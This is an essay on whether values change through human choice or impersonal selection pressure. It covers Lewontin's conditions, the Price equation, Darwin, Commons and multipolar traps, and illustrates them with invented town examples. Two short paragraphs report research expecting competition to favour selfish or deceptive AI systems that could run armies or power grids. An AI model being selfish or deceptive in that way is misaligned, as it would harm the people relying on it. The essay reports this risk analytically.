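# Human Choice and Selection Pressure in the Evolution of Values

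## What selection means and where the disagreement lies

The evolution of values is the change, over generations, in what the members of a society hold to be right or worth pursuing. Some writers explain this change by human choice, in which people compare ways of living and keep the ones they prefer. Others explain it by selection, in which variants passed from one person or generation to the next survive or spread at different rates because of their differences. In their view, competition between societies, firms or machines can favour certain values regardless of what anyone wants.

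Suppose half the shops in a town give honest weight and half give short weight, and twenty years later most of the shops are honest. One resident says this happened because customers wanted honest dealing and took their money to the shops that offered it. Her neighbour says the dishonest shops went bankrupt because clerks who had learned to cheat customers also stole from the till, and that nobody's preference for honesty played a part. If he is right about the clerks, the two residents have rival explanations. But if the dishonest shops went bankrupt because their customers left in disgust, the residents are describing different parts of the same chain of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives a parallel case from science, in which the same process can be described either as a theory's victory in a struggle between ideas or as the result of scientists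 accepting the theory for its explanatory power.

### Lewontin's three conditions

A variant is one of several alternative values, customs, institutions or designs that people can keep, copy or drop. Honest weight and short weight are the variants in the town. The usual test for whether variants undergo selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

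1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. The shops plainly vary. They meet the condition of differential fitness if honest shops close less often than dishonest ones, or open more branches. Heredity is less obvious because shops have no children, but they do have successors, as when an owner opens a second branch, a daughter takes over the counter, an apprentice sets up alone, or a newcomer copies the busiest shop in the street. The condition holds if these successors tend to weigh flour as the earlier shops did. If every new shopkeeper instead tossed a coin to decide whether to weigh honestly,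 the success of the honest shops would not affect how common honesty was in the next generation.

The conditions are permissive. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance and wrote that a cultural one would serve as well as a genetic one. He did not specify why some types do better than others. He did not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. So the angry customers and the thieving clerks count equally as sources of differential fitness. The residents disagree about what caused the difference, but both could accept that selection took place.

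Lewontin's first wording of heredity was flawed, and he corrected it in later versions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, used a simple case to show why it fails. Suppose tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and height runs in families. Average height will rise even if being tall brings no advantage in the next generation. Only the trait has to be passed on, not its advantage. A single scandal over false scales could therefore make a town more honest for decades, even after customers had forgotten it.

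Godfrey-Smith also discussed pure culling, in which some individuals die and nobody reproduces. He largely agreed that culling alone is not evolution by natural selection, though it can be part of it. As the neighbour tells it, the bankruptcy story is pure culling. The share of honest businesses rises when dishonest ones close, but whether honesty spreads depends on who replaces them.

An equation due to George Price, which Godfrey-Smith examined at length, separates the two things that matter here:

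change in the average of Z = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is the trait and w is fitness relative to the average. The covariance Cov(w, Z) measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more successors. The other term is the average difference in the trait between successors and their parents, weighted by how many successors each parent leaves.

Suppose the town has 50 honest shops (Z = 1) and 50 dishonest ones (Z = 0). After ten years each honest shop has left 1.2 shops on average, counting itself if it survived, and each dishonest shop has left 0.8. If every successor behaves as its parent did, the town now has 60 honest shops and 40 dishonest ones. The covariance is 0.1, the other term is zero, and the honest share has risen by ten percentage points. If instead one in six successors of the honest shops (10 of the 60) starts cheating, the town is back to 50 of each, even though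 honest shops had the same advantage as before. Godfrey-Smith took a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals leave more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet the population stays the same because offspring tend to be a little poorer than their parents.

Human preferences can affect either term of the sum. Customers who like honest dealing help raise the 1.2, and an heir who decides that cheating is profitable changes the second term. The equation doesn't show whether a number resulted from anyone's preferences.

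### Fitness, selection pressure and drift

Fitness is the expected rate at which a variant survives and spreads by copying in a given environment. If it were instead the number of successors a shop actually left, "the fittest survive" would mean only that the survivors survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports wide agreement among philosophers that treating fitness as a probabilistic disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break, avoids this problem. An honest shop can therefore have higher fitness than a competitor and still be destroyed early by a chance event such as a fire.

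Working out the expected rate takes more than averaging. In another of Brandon's examples, one line of organisms leaves two offspring every year, while a second leaves one and three in alternate years. Both lines average two, but after two years a founder of the first has four descendants and a founder of the second has three. A shop whose profits vary widely from year to year can lose ground in the same way to a steadier rival with the same average.

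Fitness also depends on where the variant is. A trader who gives short weight loses little at a fair where strangers pass through once, but a great deal in a village where the same buyers come back every week. Those returning buyers are a selection pressure, meaning a lasting feature of the environment that makes some variants do better than others. Selection pressure is different from competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, distinguishes the two because rivals may be under competitive pressure even where adaptation is impossible. Selection can also happen without competition, as it does among Lewontin's bacteria, which do not compete for anything scarce.

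Drift is change in the mix of variants that selection does not direct. Millstein (2007), in *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection*, distinguishes the two by cause. Under selection, heritable differences between individuals are causally relevant to their differing success, and under drift they are not. Suppose a fire destroys a street where most of the cheats happen to trade. The honest share rises by drift. If the street burned because the cheats had bribed the fire inspector, the case looks much more like selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on genetic drift (2016), philosophers agree that drift involves chance but on little else. Still, Millstein's distinction is enough to rule out the common shortcut of inferring that honesty was favoured from a count of honest shops before and after. In a town with six shops, luck alone could easily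 produce the same result.

### What a value is and how it passes on

In this dispute, a value is a lasting disposition to treat something as worth doing or protecting, strong enough to guide action even when that means giving something up. A shopkeeper who gives full weight only while the inspector is in the room follows an honest practice but does not hold honesty as a value. Customers and courts mostly see the practice, so a pressure that acts on what they can see may spread honest weighing under inspection without spreading much honesty.

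Researchers who study cultural evolution commonly define culture as information that people learn from one another, through teaching, imitation and other means, and that can affect what they do. Values fit this definition, and Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, list them among the things people learn from others, along with beliefs and practices. Parents pass on honesty through praise and scolding. Apprentices pick it up by imitation, perhaps without knowing the master's reasons. A law on weights and measures binds traders whether or not they value honesty, though some may come to believe in the rule after years of obeying it. Training covers deliberate instruction and, in machine learning, also adjusting a model until its outputs score well on some objective.

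None of this requires exact copying. Chudek and colleagues imagine a young hunter deciding how long to make his arrows. He watches the three most successful hunters and averages the lengths of their arrows. His arrow copies nobody's, but he has still inherited something, and he chose whom to learn from. If everyone learns this way and a best length exists, arrow lengths will under many conditions converge on it, even if nobody understands aerodynamics. Copying errors also matter less than one might fear. In a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, individuals are poor at working out what others think, but they lean towards the most common view, which helps it stay common.

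Lewontin is one of the critics of extending selection to culture. In 1999, he and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart of reproduction or natural selection, and that evolutionary schemes leave out the power relations and particular histories that explain why cultures change. The town, for example, may have become honest because one landlord owned every lease and evicted the cheats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cultural evolution, defenders reply that an account in terms of selection needs only variation, resemblance over time, and some variants gaining because they suit local demands better. That reply seems adequate as a defence of the vocabulary, but anyone who says that selection made the town honest still has to explain who or what did the selecting.

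### Selection by choice and impersonal selection

In selection by choice, people decide which variants continue based on what they want. The landlord does this, as do customers who pay a little more to deal with a shopkeeper they can trust. In impersonal selection, variants continue because of their effects on survival, resources or numbers, whether or not anyone prefers them. The thieving clerks are an example, because they cost dishonest shops money even in a town where nobody minds being cheated.

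A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that people stopped caring about the variant while everything else stayed the same. If honest shops would still win, the selection is impersonal. If customers care nothing for honesty and simply buy where their money gets them the most flour, their choices ruin the cheats, but they are choosing shops for the flour. Honesty spreads because of its effect on a shop's takings, so the selection for honesty is impersonal even though every step involves a human decision. The residents' stories are one explanation if the cheats failed because customers wanted honest dealing, and two if the cheats failed for some other reason.

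Lewens, in *Cultural Selection* (2024), reports a similar but older distinction from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who built some of the first mathematical models of cultural change. They separated a learned trait's effect on its bearer's chances of surviving and reproducing from how likely the next person who encounters the trait is to accept it. They used the term "cultural selection" only for differences in acceptance. Acceptance includes more than choice, though. The young hunter accepts an arrow length because successful men use it, and he would probably have copied a useless decoration on the shaft too.

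### The questions that follow

Darwin thought that impersonal pressures act on values in real societies, not just in invented towns. As Lewens retells it, Darwin held that tribes with many loyal, obedient and sympathetic members would defeat other tribes, and he called this natural selection. He explained the later widening of sympathy to foreigners and strangers by language, experience and reasoning instead. A single history of morals can evidently include both kinds of process, and how much each contributed is an empirical question. In 1970, Lewontin found plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct verification.

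Theorists disagree about whether deliberate choice counts as selection. Lewens describes some who say it does, because when kayak builders look at several techniques and adopt the ones they prefer, the techniques reproduce at different rates and Lewontin's conditions hold. Sceptics answer that once the explanation rests on what people recognise, prefer and keep, calling this "selection" adds little to what historians and social scientists already say. Darwin's division of selection into kinds is relevant to this dispute.

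The distinction between human choice and selection pressure also matters for forecasts about AI. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers, consumers and regulators influence which AI models people use, copy or ban, and they compare this influence to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. A model may spread because people want the values it displays or because the firms that run it outgrow those that do not. Several writers, including Dan Hendrycks, expect competition to favour selfish systems.

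This matters for catastrophic risk because selfish or deceptive systems could do great harm if they ran armies or power grids. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting systems for outdoing their rivals could favour those traits. If impersonal pressures determine which systems spread, developers' good intentions will not prevent that outcome, but if people still do the selecting, the danger depends on what they select for and whether they keep the power to select.

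## Whether deliberate choice counts as selection

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with how pigeon fanciers, sheep farmers and gardeners chose which animals and plants to breed, before turning to nature. Whether deliberate choice and natural selection are one process or two is still disputed, and the answer affects how much of the history of values a theory of selection can explain.

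### Darwin's methodical, unconscious and natural selection

In methodical selection, a breeder has a standard in mind, such as a pigeon with a bigger crop, and mates only the birds that come nearest to it. In unconscious selection, people breed from their best animals without any thought of altering the breed. Darwin's example was a man who wants good pointers, so he gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of those. After enough owners do the same, the breed changes. Darwin also described two English farmers, Buckley and Burgess, who kept sheep of the same pure stock for over fifty years. The two flocks ended up looking like different varieties, though neither man had wanted or expected this. In natural selection, no owner is needed, because when food runs short, the animals that cope best leave the most young.

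Darwin grouped methodical, unconscious and natural selection together because the same process occurs in each, and all three meet the conditions that Lewontin later set out. As Room (2012) retells it in *Evolution and the Arts of Civilisation*, Darwin started from what breeders did and made a mental leap to scarcity, which culls the less fit as rigorously as breeders do, but more slowly. Unconscious selection made that leap smaller, since it changes a breed without anyone trying to. Darwin admitted that unconscious selection shades into methodical selection. He also conceded that "natural selection" was in some respects a bad term, because it seems to imply a conscious chooser.

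The pointer owners and the pigeon fanciers both practise selection by choice, since their animals would have turned out differently if they had wanted something else. Both also practise domestication, in which another agent controls which individuals or designs reproduce, as developers may do with AI systems. But only the pigeon fanciers choose what the breed will become. Most choices of values are more like those of the pointer owners, who are each just choosing a dog. For example, customers who walk out of a shop that cheats want to buy flour without being cheated, and few mean to reform the town's morals.

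Room makes a related point about markets. Breeders and entrepreneurs offer new variants, but buyers decide which ones last. Room calls the result as blind as natural selection because nobody intends it. That is true of the overall result, though each buyer knows what he is buying. Room adds that powerful people bend markets to protect their position, for example through patents or by capturing the best schools for their children. A value can therefore spread because many people want it or because the few people who control the choice want it.

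### Commons and purposeful selection

In the 1890s, the American economist John R. Commons called "natural selection" a misnomer because he thought selection involves intention, while nature merely lets some things survive. According to Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, he later argued repeatedly that institutions evolve by artificial rather than natural selection.

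Commons (1931), in *Institutional Economics*, defined an institution as "collective action in control, liberation and expansion of individual action". This covers customs as well as trade unions and states. He described how courts turn customs into law. When two parties dispute a custom, a judge, an arbitrator or the officers of a stock exchange decide between them. The decision becomes a precedent, which makes the custom more precise and backs it with organised force.

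Suppose some grain dealers in a county sell by the heaped bushel and others by the level bushel. A buyer sues, and the court rules that a bushel means a level bushel. Heaped bushels soon disappear from the county's markets because a judge compared two customs and enforced one. This is selection by choice, though the judge chose for everyone and the dealers may dislike the result.

Commons did not think purpose explained everything. He pointed out that a businessman who refuses to take cheques cannot stay in business, and thought such customs could bind people more tightly than a dictator's decrees. The pressure on that businessman is largely impersonal, because his trade would suffer even if nobody cared about cheques for their own sake.

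In *Institutional Evolution through Purposeful Selection*, Vanberg (1997) reads Commons as a constitutional economist, one who studies how people choose the rules they live under. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008), which Vanberg co-wrote, cites him and Commons for the claim that political communities can adopt rules that replace natural selection with purposeful selection.

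"Replace" may be too strong a word. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that societies whose members choose their institutions still compete with other societies, and that some of those institutions will fail despite everyone's intentions. If buyers go to the next county to avoid the level bushel, the court's choice may not last. So purposeful selection can take over where a rule applies, while impersonal selection continues among communities with different rules.

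### Generalized Darwinism and the objection from intention

Aldrich and colleagues defend generalized Darwinism, the view that variation, inheritance and selection apply far beyond biology. They apply it to any population whose members differ, face local scarcity, can perish, and can pass on solutions to their problems, which includes business firms as well as amoebas. They insist that this is a generalisation and not an analogy. The laws of motion similarly cover both planets and billiard balls without implying that one is a kind of the other.

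Their definition of selection compares a population before and after its members interact with their environment. Selection has taken place if the later members resemble some of the earlier ones and how common each type becomes depends on its properties in that environment. The environment can include a mind that makes choices, but the definition does not require one.

Hodgson (2009), in *Learning From Early Attempts to Generalize Darwinian Principles to Social Evolution*, traces the idea of applying natural selection to society back to Darwin and to writers who took it up from the 1870s on. He credits two later authors, the philosopher David Ritchie and the economist Thorstein Veblen, with first treating customs and institutions, and not just individuals or groups of individuals, as the things selected. Ritchie wrote in 1896 of a "natural selection" of ideas, customs and institutions, and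 Veblen soon afterwards wrote of a natural selection of institutions. Ritchie saw that a people can give up a custom and live on, and that a custom can outlive the people who began it, so values can be selected without anyone dying. He also noticed that one person belongs to several institutions at once, so selection among families, for example, may conflict with selection among nations.

The standard objection is that people, unlike Darwinian processes, have intentions. They foresee and plan, and they can change their customs on purpose. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that artificial and natural selection share one definition when stated abstractly enough, which is why Darwin could use the breeder as his model. They add that the breeder is himself a product of evolution, and that his aims, like his pigeons, need explaining. Hodgson (2004), in *Thorstein Veblen and Darwinism*, finds the same position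 in Veblen, who held that intentions are real causes and have causes of their own.

Deliberate choice fits the definition of selection because it affects which variants continue, and it would do so even if human intentions had no causes. Intentions do have causes, but that isn't what makes choice a form of selection, since a roof tile's fall has causes too and isn't selection. The causes matter for deciding whether a choice is part of an impersonal process. If a taste for honest dealing spread long ago because honest families prospered, then customers' choice of honest shops today is a late step in such a process, but not if the taste came from sermons and argument. The customers' choices would look the same either way.

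Hodgson and Knudsen also borrow the psychologist Donald Campbell's argument that foresight is only as good as the tested knowledge behind it, so people who launch something truly new cannot judge its chances. The argument works for novelties but has less force when people choose between familiar options, as a town does when it has lived with both honest and dishonest shops. Lewis and Steinmo (2012) give intention a different role, in which human thought keeps generating new variants and selection then acts on them. This suggests that "deliberate choice" covers two activities, making or altering variants and picking among them. Aldrich and colleagues keep the two apart even where people do both.

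### Guided variation, biased transmission and natural selection

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson drew a similar distinction in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), an early mathematical treatment of cultural change. They separated guided variation, biased transmission and the natural selection of cultural variants, among other processes. A village that lives by fishing a lake can illustrate these three. Some villagers think it wrong to keep young fish, while others keep whatever they catch.

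Guided variation happens when people learn something, revise it based on their own experience or reasoning, and pass on the revised version. Suppose a woman grows up believing that young fish should be thrown back. After some bad seasons, she works out that the big old females lay most of the eggs, decides that the real duty is to spare them, and teaches her children the new rule.

In biased transmission, people are more likely to adopt some of the existing variants than others. If a young man hears both views about young fish and adopts restraint because it strikes him as fairer, this is selection by choice. It is also biased transmission if he follows the owner of the best boat or does whatever most of his neighbours do. In those cases he chooses whom to follow and picks up their value as a result, much as the young hunter gets his arrow length from successful men.

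Natural selection of cultural variants happens when holding a variant affects whether people survive, stay, have children or come to teach others. Suppose the families who keep every fish they catch empty their end of the lake and move to the city. The share of villagers who believe in restraint rises, even if nobody has changed his mind or preferred one view to the other. Values can also spread through teaching, as when a villager who puts learning before family has no children but becomes the schoolteacher and passes his values on to thirty pupils.

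*An Evolutionary Theory of Commons Management* (Richerson, Boyd and Paciotti, 2002) applies evolutionary theory to shared resources like the lake, treating them as one case of the wider problem of cooperation. A real fishing village would probably show all of these processes at once, and we couldn't tell them apart by counting who believes what.

### What the Price equation puts on each side

The Price equation helps to sort them out. With w as a plain count of successors, not relative to the average, it reads:

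mean fitness × Δ(mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In the village, z is 1 for a person who values restraint and 0 for anyone else. Mean z is then the share of people who value restraint, and Δ(mean z) is the change in that share. Each person's w is the number of copies their view leaves in the next round, including their own view if they keep it. Mean fitness is the average of w, which is 1 if the population stays the same size. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a copy and its original. Aldrich and colleagues describe this term as a transmission effect, so we can call it the "transmission term."

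Suppose the village has 100 people and 40 of them hold the value. Each holder's view leaves 1.2 copies on average and each non-holder's view leaves 0.867, and every copy is faithful. The next round has 40 × 1.2 = 48 holders and 60 × 0.867 = 52 non-holders. The covariance is the mean of w times z, minus the mean of w times the mean of z:

Cov(w, z) = (0.40 × 1.2) − (1 × 0.40) = 0.08

The transmission term is zero because no copy differs from its original, so the entire rise in the share of holders, from 40 to 48 per cent, comes from the covariance. If the village had also doubled in size, with every w twice as large, the covariance would be 0.16 and mean fitness 2, so the share would still have risen by 0.08.

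Now suppose that everybody simply lives on into the next round, so that w is 1 for each person, and that eight of the non-holders are talked round by sheer force of argument. The village again has 48 holders. This time the covariance is zero, because holders and non-holders leave equally many successors. The change sits in the transmission term, where eight people out of 100 have each gone from 0 to 1:

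E(w Δz) = 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08

The two villages are indistinguishable in a census. In the first, selection did all the work, and in the second it did none.

This result depends on what counts as a successor. In the second village, each person succeeded his or her earlier self. But if the eight converts adopted the value from neighbours, one could equally say that the neighbours' view gained eight copies and the other view lost eight, which would put the change in the covariance. Since values pass from person to person, it is more useful to treat a view as the successor of the view it came from. People who adopt a neighbour's value then add to the covariance, while people who reach it by reasoning for themselves from their earlier beliefs add to the transmission term, because they did not copy a holder's view.

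Choosing among variants is therefore selection, but redesigning or rethinking one is not. Biased transmission and the natural selection of cultural variants count toward the covariance term, and guided variation counts toward the transmission term. The judge who enforces the level bushel is choosing among variants. If he also defines "level" more exactly than any dealer had, he is redesigning one too, so his single judgment contributes to both terms.

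As with the honest shops, we can't tell from the covariance alone whether anyone's preferences produced it. It can also include luck when w counts the copies people actually left. To establish that a change was selection by choice, we need evidence about why people copied what they did.

### The case against

In 1999, Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin denied that culture has a real counterpart of reproduction. They drew on Lewontin's distinction between transformational and variational change. In transformational change, every member of a population changes in much the same way, as stars do when they age. In variational change, the members may stay as they are while the mix shifts, because some types leave more successors. Darwin's theory is variational, but much cultural change looks transformational. If a parliament changes the legal weight of a loaf, every baker in the country changes his practice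 in the same week, though no type of baker has left more successors than another. The explanation is who controlled the parliament and what they wanted.

That case would go into the transmission term, so it is a real limit on selection, not just a dispute about terminology. The broader claim about reproduction is weaker. Aldrich and colleagues observe that copying takes very different forms even within biology. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases, spread by touching normal proteins and making them misfold too. This is more like persuading a neighbour than having a child, yet biologists widely regard prions as replicators.

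Aldrich and colleagues say that laughter spreading through a room is contagion without inheritance, because it triggers a disposition that people already have. Inheritance requires the recipient to gain a new disposition and be able to pass it on, so a crowd that cheers for honesty one afternoon may not have inherited anything.

Fracchia and Lewontin's complaint about power, which Room shares, is a fair criticism of many evolutionary accounts. But an account of selection can include power, because the landlord who evicts tenants for cheating is selecting by choice. The vocabulary of selection cannot, however, explain why the landlord had that power.

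The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes object on different grounds. Under Witt's continuity hypothesis, biological evolution shaped human beings and still limits what they can do, but culture changes in its own ways within those limits. Witt defines evolution as a system's transformation of itself over time. He thinks the spread of novelties drives cultural change, and that a theory centred on selection would misidentify the cause.

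Aldrich and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, every supporter of generalized Darwinism accepts the continuity. They treat the rest as the claim that the transmission term is larger than the covariance, which could well be true but has to be tested against evidence. Stoelhorst (2008), in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*, also treats continuity and generalized Darwinism as parts of one framework. Witt's position is also ambiguous when put in terms of the equation. Inventing a new custom belongs to the transmission term, but if the custom then spreads because people copy it in preference to others, that is selection.

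Another reply, which Aldrich and colleagues credit to Pavel Pelikan, is that without selection nothing would get rid of useless novelties. This seems hasty, because people can try a new custom, find that it does them no good and think of something better, without any rival having to outcompete it. It is hard to say how much of the change in a society's values happens this way, because that would take records of who learned what from whom and who changed their minds.

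Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, separates two claims that both camps tend to conflate. He thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to culture at some level of abstraction, but he denies that social scientists must therefore change how they work. His main reason is that a biologist who finds that a trait makes no difference to fitness can attribute its frequency to drift and stop there, while a historian who finds the same about a religious custom still has nearly everything to explain, including who taught it and what it meant to them. On this view, Fracchia and Lewontin are probably wrong about the logic of selection but often right that historians can learn little from it.

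### Darwinian spaces and de-Darwinizing

If choice sometimes selects and sometimes redesigns, no single yes or no answer fits culture as a whole. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) instead places populations in a space with a separate axis for each feature that makes them more or less Darwinian. One axis is how faithfully offspring resemble their parents. Another is how smoothly fitness varies, meaning whether a small change in a variant makes only a small difference to its success. A third is how far success depends on the variants' own traits rather than their location. Bacteria evolving resistance to a drug score high on all three and are a paradigm case. Other populations meet the minimum conditions for selection but lie far from the paradigm cases.

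Customs of fair weighing are fairly close to a paradigm case of selection if apprentices copy their masters closely and honest shops do better because they are honest. The official creed of a kingdom is much further from one. The king can rewrite it overnight, so fidelity is low, and it may spread because his army is large rather than because of anything in the creed. Both cases involve deliberate choice, but they differ greatly in how closely they resemble the paradigm case.

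Populations can also move away from the paradigm corner, a shift Godfrey-Smith called "de-Darwinizing". His leading example is the cells of an animal's body. They descend from single-celled ancestors that competed freely, but in an animal only the cells that produce eggs and sperm can leave descendants in the next generation. A skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours therefore gains no lasting advantage. The body restrains such competition, and cancer develops when that restraint fails.

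The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to culture in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He argued that the first words and customs spread much as viruses do, among people who had little idea why some caught on. As people came to understand what they were copying, they began to compare, criticise and plan, and cultural change became less Darwinian. Dennett compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, which looks surprisingly similar. No termite has a plan of the mound, whereas Gaudí drew and argued for his design before the builders carried it out.

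For Dennett, the move from blind selection to deliberate design is gradual and remains incomplete. Even Gaudí worked with inherited ideas and techniques, and a finished design still has to win people over. L. L. Zamenhof published the international language Esperanto in 1887, after years of deliberate work on its grammar and vocabulary. Since then, its number of speakers has depended on how many people learn it when they could be learning English, and how many teach it to their children. A value that a philosopher works out by argument has to spread in the same way.

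## When choice alone can spread a value

People may accept a value that a philosopher reached by argument, and the value may still die out if those who hold it keep losing customers, land or pupils to those who do not. Whether it survives depends on how strongly people prefer it and how much holding it puts them at a disadvantage.

### A two-step model

A small model shows how preference and cost combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real society. Each round has two steps, and both change the odds of a value, meaning the number of people who hold it divided by the number who do not. Competition multiplies the odds by (1 − c), where c is the competitive cost of holding the value. Choice then multiplies them by (1 + b), where b is the strength of people's preference for it. The value spreads only if

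(1 + b)(1 − c) > 1

Suppose half the shops in a town give honest weight, so the odds start at 1. If c is 0.10, competition lowers the odds to 0.90. If b is 0.05, customers' choices bring them back up to 0.945, and honesty has lost ground. Over twenty rounds, small differences add up:

| Cost (c) | Preference (b) | Change in odds per round | Honest share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | × 1.05 | 73% |
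| 0.10 | 0.05 | × 0.945 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | × 1.035 | 67% |

When honesty carries no competitive disadvantage, a mild preference for it spreads it to nearly three quarters of the shops. The same preference fails when honest shops face a disadvantage (c) of 10 per cent a round. For honesty to spread in that case, the strength of the preference (b) must exceed c / (1 − c), or about 0.111. If competition halved the odds of a shop being honest each round, choice would have to more than double them.

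The preference also has to last. Suppose b is 0.15 for ten rounds, which raises honest shops to 59 per cent of the total, and customers then stop caring about honesty. Competition wipes out the whole gain within four rounds, and by round twenty the share of honest shops has fallen to 33 per cent. Choice alone can therefore spread a value that is only a small competitive disadvantage, but a larger disadvantage requires a preference that is both strong and sustained.

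Both b and c belong to the covariance term of the Price equation, because people in the model pick among existing values and never revise them. The model also has competition and choice each act once per round, which is often unrealistic. If customers reconsider where to shop ten times in the years it takes a shop to fail, even the weak preference outweighs competition, since 1.05¹⁰ × 0.90 is about 1.47. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), an overview of research on cultural evolution, points out that culture changes slowly when each person passes it to one or a few others, and faster when one person reaches many. With a popular preacher, choice can therefore act many times in the time competition takes to act once.

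*Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) goes further and argues that changes people acquire during their lives outweigh the slower effect of natural selection between generations. That argument is mostly about people creating and altering ideas, which the model leaves out. It also depends on the assumption that competition is slow, but a price war can close a shop in months.

Conformity to the majority raises b for a common value and can make it negative for a rare one. A new value may therefore have to overcome conformity as well as its own disadvantages.

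### Pressures made of individual choices

In the model, c often consists of other people's choices, though it looks like an outside force. Suppose two grocers in a village, A and B, share ten units of weekly trade equally, and both value a day of rest. If only one opens on Sunday, he takes three units of the other's trade. For each grocer, losing the day of rest is as bad as losing two units of trade. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

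| | B closes on Sunday | B opens on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes on Sunday** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A opens on Sunday** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B closes, A gets 6 by opening and 5 by closing. If B opens, A gets 3 by opening and 2 by closing. A does better to open either way, and so does B. So both open and get 3 each, although they would have gotten 5 each if both had closed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

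Both grocers freely choose to open on Sundays, but the selection is impersonal because Sunday opening spreads through its effect on trade. At first they stop resting on Sundays but may still value the day off. Their children, who grow up in the shop and never have a free Sunday, may not come to value it.

The best-known statement of the idea is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for the way a system can produce results that none of its members want. He called such situations multipolar traps. In a typical trap, people compete for something such as profit, and one of them finds he can get more of it by giving up something else he values. The others have to do the same or fail. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more and the value is gone. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded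 island made art until one sect gave it up to spend more time looking for food. Members of that sect survived more often, and eventually no rats made art.

The blogger Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen scenarios in *Meditations on Moloch*, which differ in how harsh the competition is. In one, the rats who keep making art die. In another, scientists in a field with poor statistical methods simply gain nothing by being the first to adopt better ones.

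Alexander thought that four things hold these traps back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and competition that rewards giving people what they want. A coffee plantation, for instance, will lose customers if its coffee gets too bad and workers if its wages get too low. But if a new pesticide raises the yield and secretly makes coffee drinkers ill, competition favours using it, because customers can only act on what they can see. Alexander expected technology to weaken all four restraints. Most of his cases are thought experiments or quick sketches, so they show that traps are possible but not how common they are.

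An experiment with American students seems to have found a real case of people using a product they would prefer that nobody around them used. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to quit while everyone else stayed on. But the same users would have paid $24 on average to have it switched off for all participating students at their university, themselves included. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay for a collective switch-off. The most common reason they gave for using the platform was fear of missing out.

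A general dislike of technology companies does not explain this result, because people who used navigation apps still valued them highly when asked about switching them off for everyone. One weakness is that only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. The averages above also leave out students who did not use TikTok. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that including them raises the average payment offered for a collective switch-off to $43.

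### What agreement and enforcement change

The grocers could promise each other to close on Sundays, but a promise wouldn't change the payoffs in the table, and each would still gain one unit by breaking it. Now suppose the village fines anyone who opens on a Sunday two units. Opening then brings 4 instead of 6 if the other grocer closes, and 1 instead of 3 if the other opens, so closing is better in both cases. Each grocer gives up the freedom to open and ends up two units a week better off.

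Sometimes the grocers don't need the fine. If they expect to trade side by side for years, each can respond to a broken promise by opening too, so the cheat gains one unit this week and loses two every week after. This works for two neighbours who can see each other's doors, but much less well for two hundred shops spread over a county, where it is hard to punish one cheat without hurting everyone else.

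The students' answers suggest that a promise alone would be unreliable at a university too. Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users to suppose that all the other participating students had been offered money to leave the platform. About 72 per cent still wanted payment to leave, and the average price was $39. Many of those who would welcome everyone leaving together would apparently be tempted to stay after the others had left.

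Concern for other people could deter some harmful acts, as a fine would. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can triumph if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. That would not be enough to keep the grocers closed on Sundays. Opening gains a grocer one unit and takes three from his neighbour, so he would prefer to close only if he cared about his neighbour's losses more than a third as much as his own. If we read "95 per cent selfish" as giving other people's losses a weight of 5 per cent, it prevents only acts that harm others more than twenty times as much as they benefit the person who does them. Some pollution is probably that harmful relative to its benefit, but most ordinary commercial rivalry isn't.

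An agreement also has to cover everyone who can take the trade. If a supermarket in the next town opens on Sundays, the village fine may ruin both grocers. Alexander considered the extreme remedy of an absolute monarch, who has already won every competition and can impose any rule. He admitted that everyone would then depend on one man's whims. Real monarchs still face competition, because they have to keep their generals and officials loyal or lose the throne.

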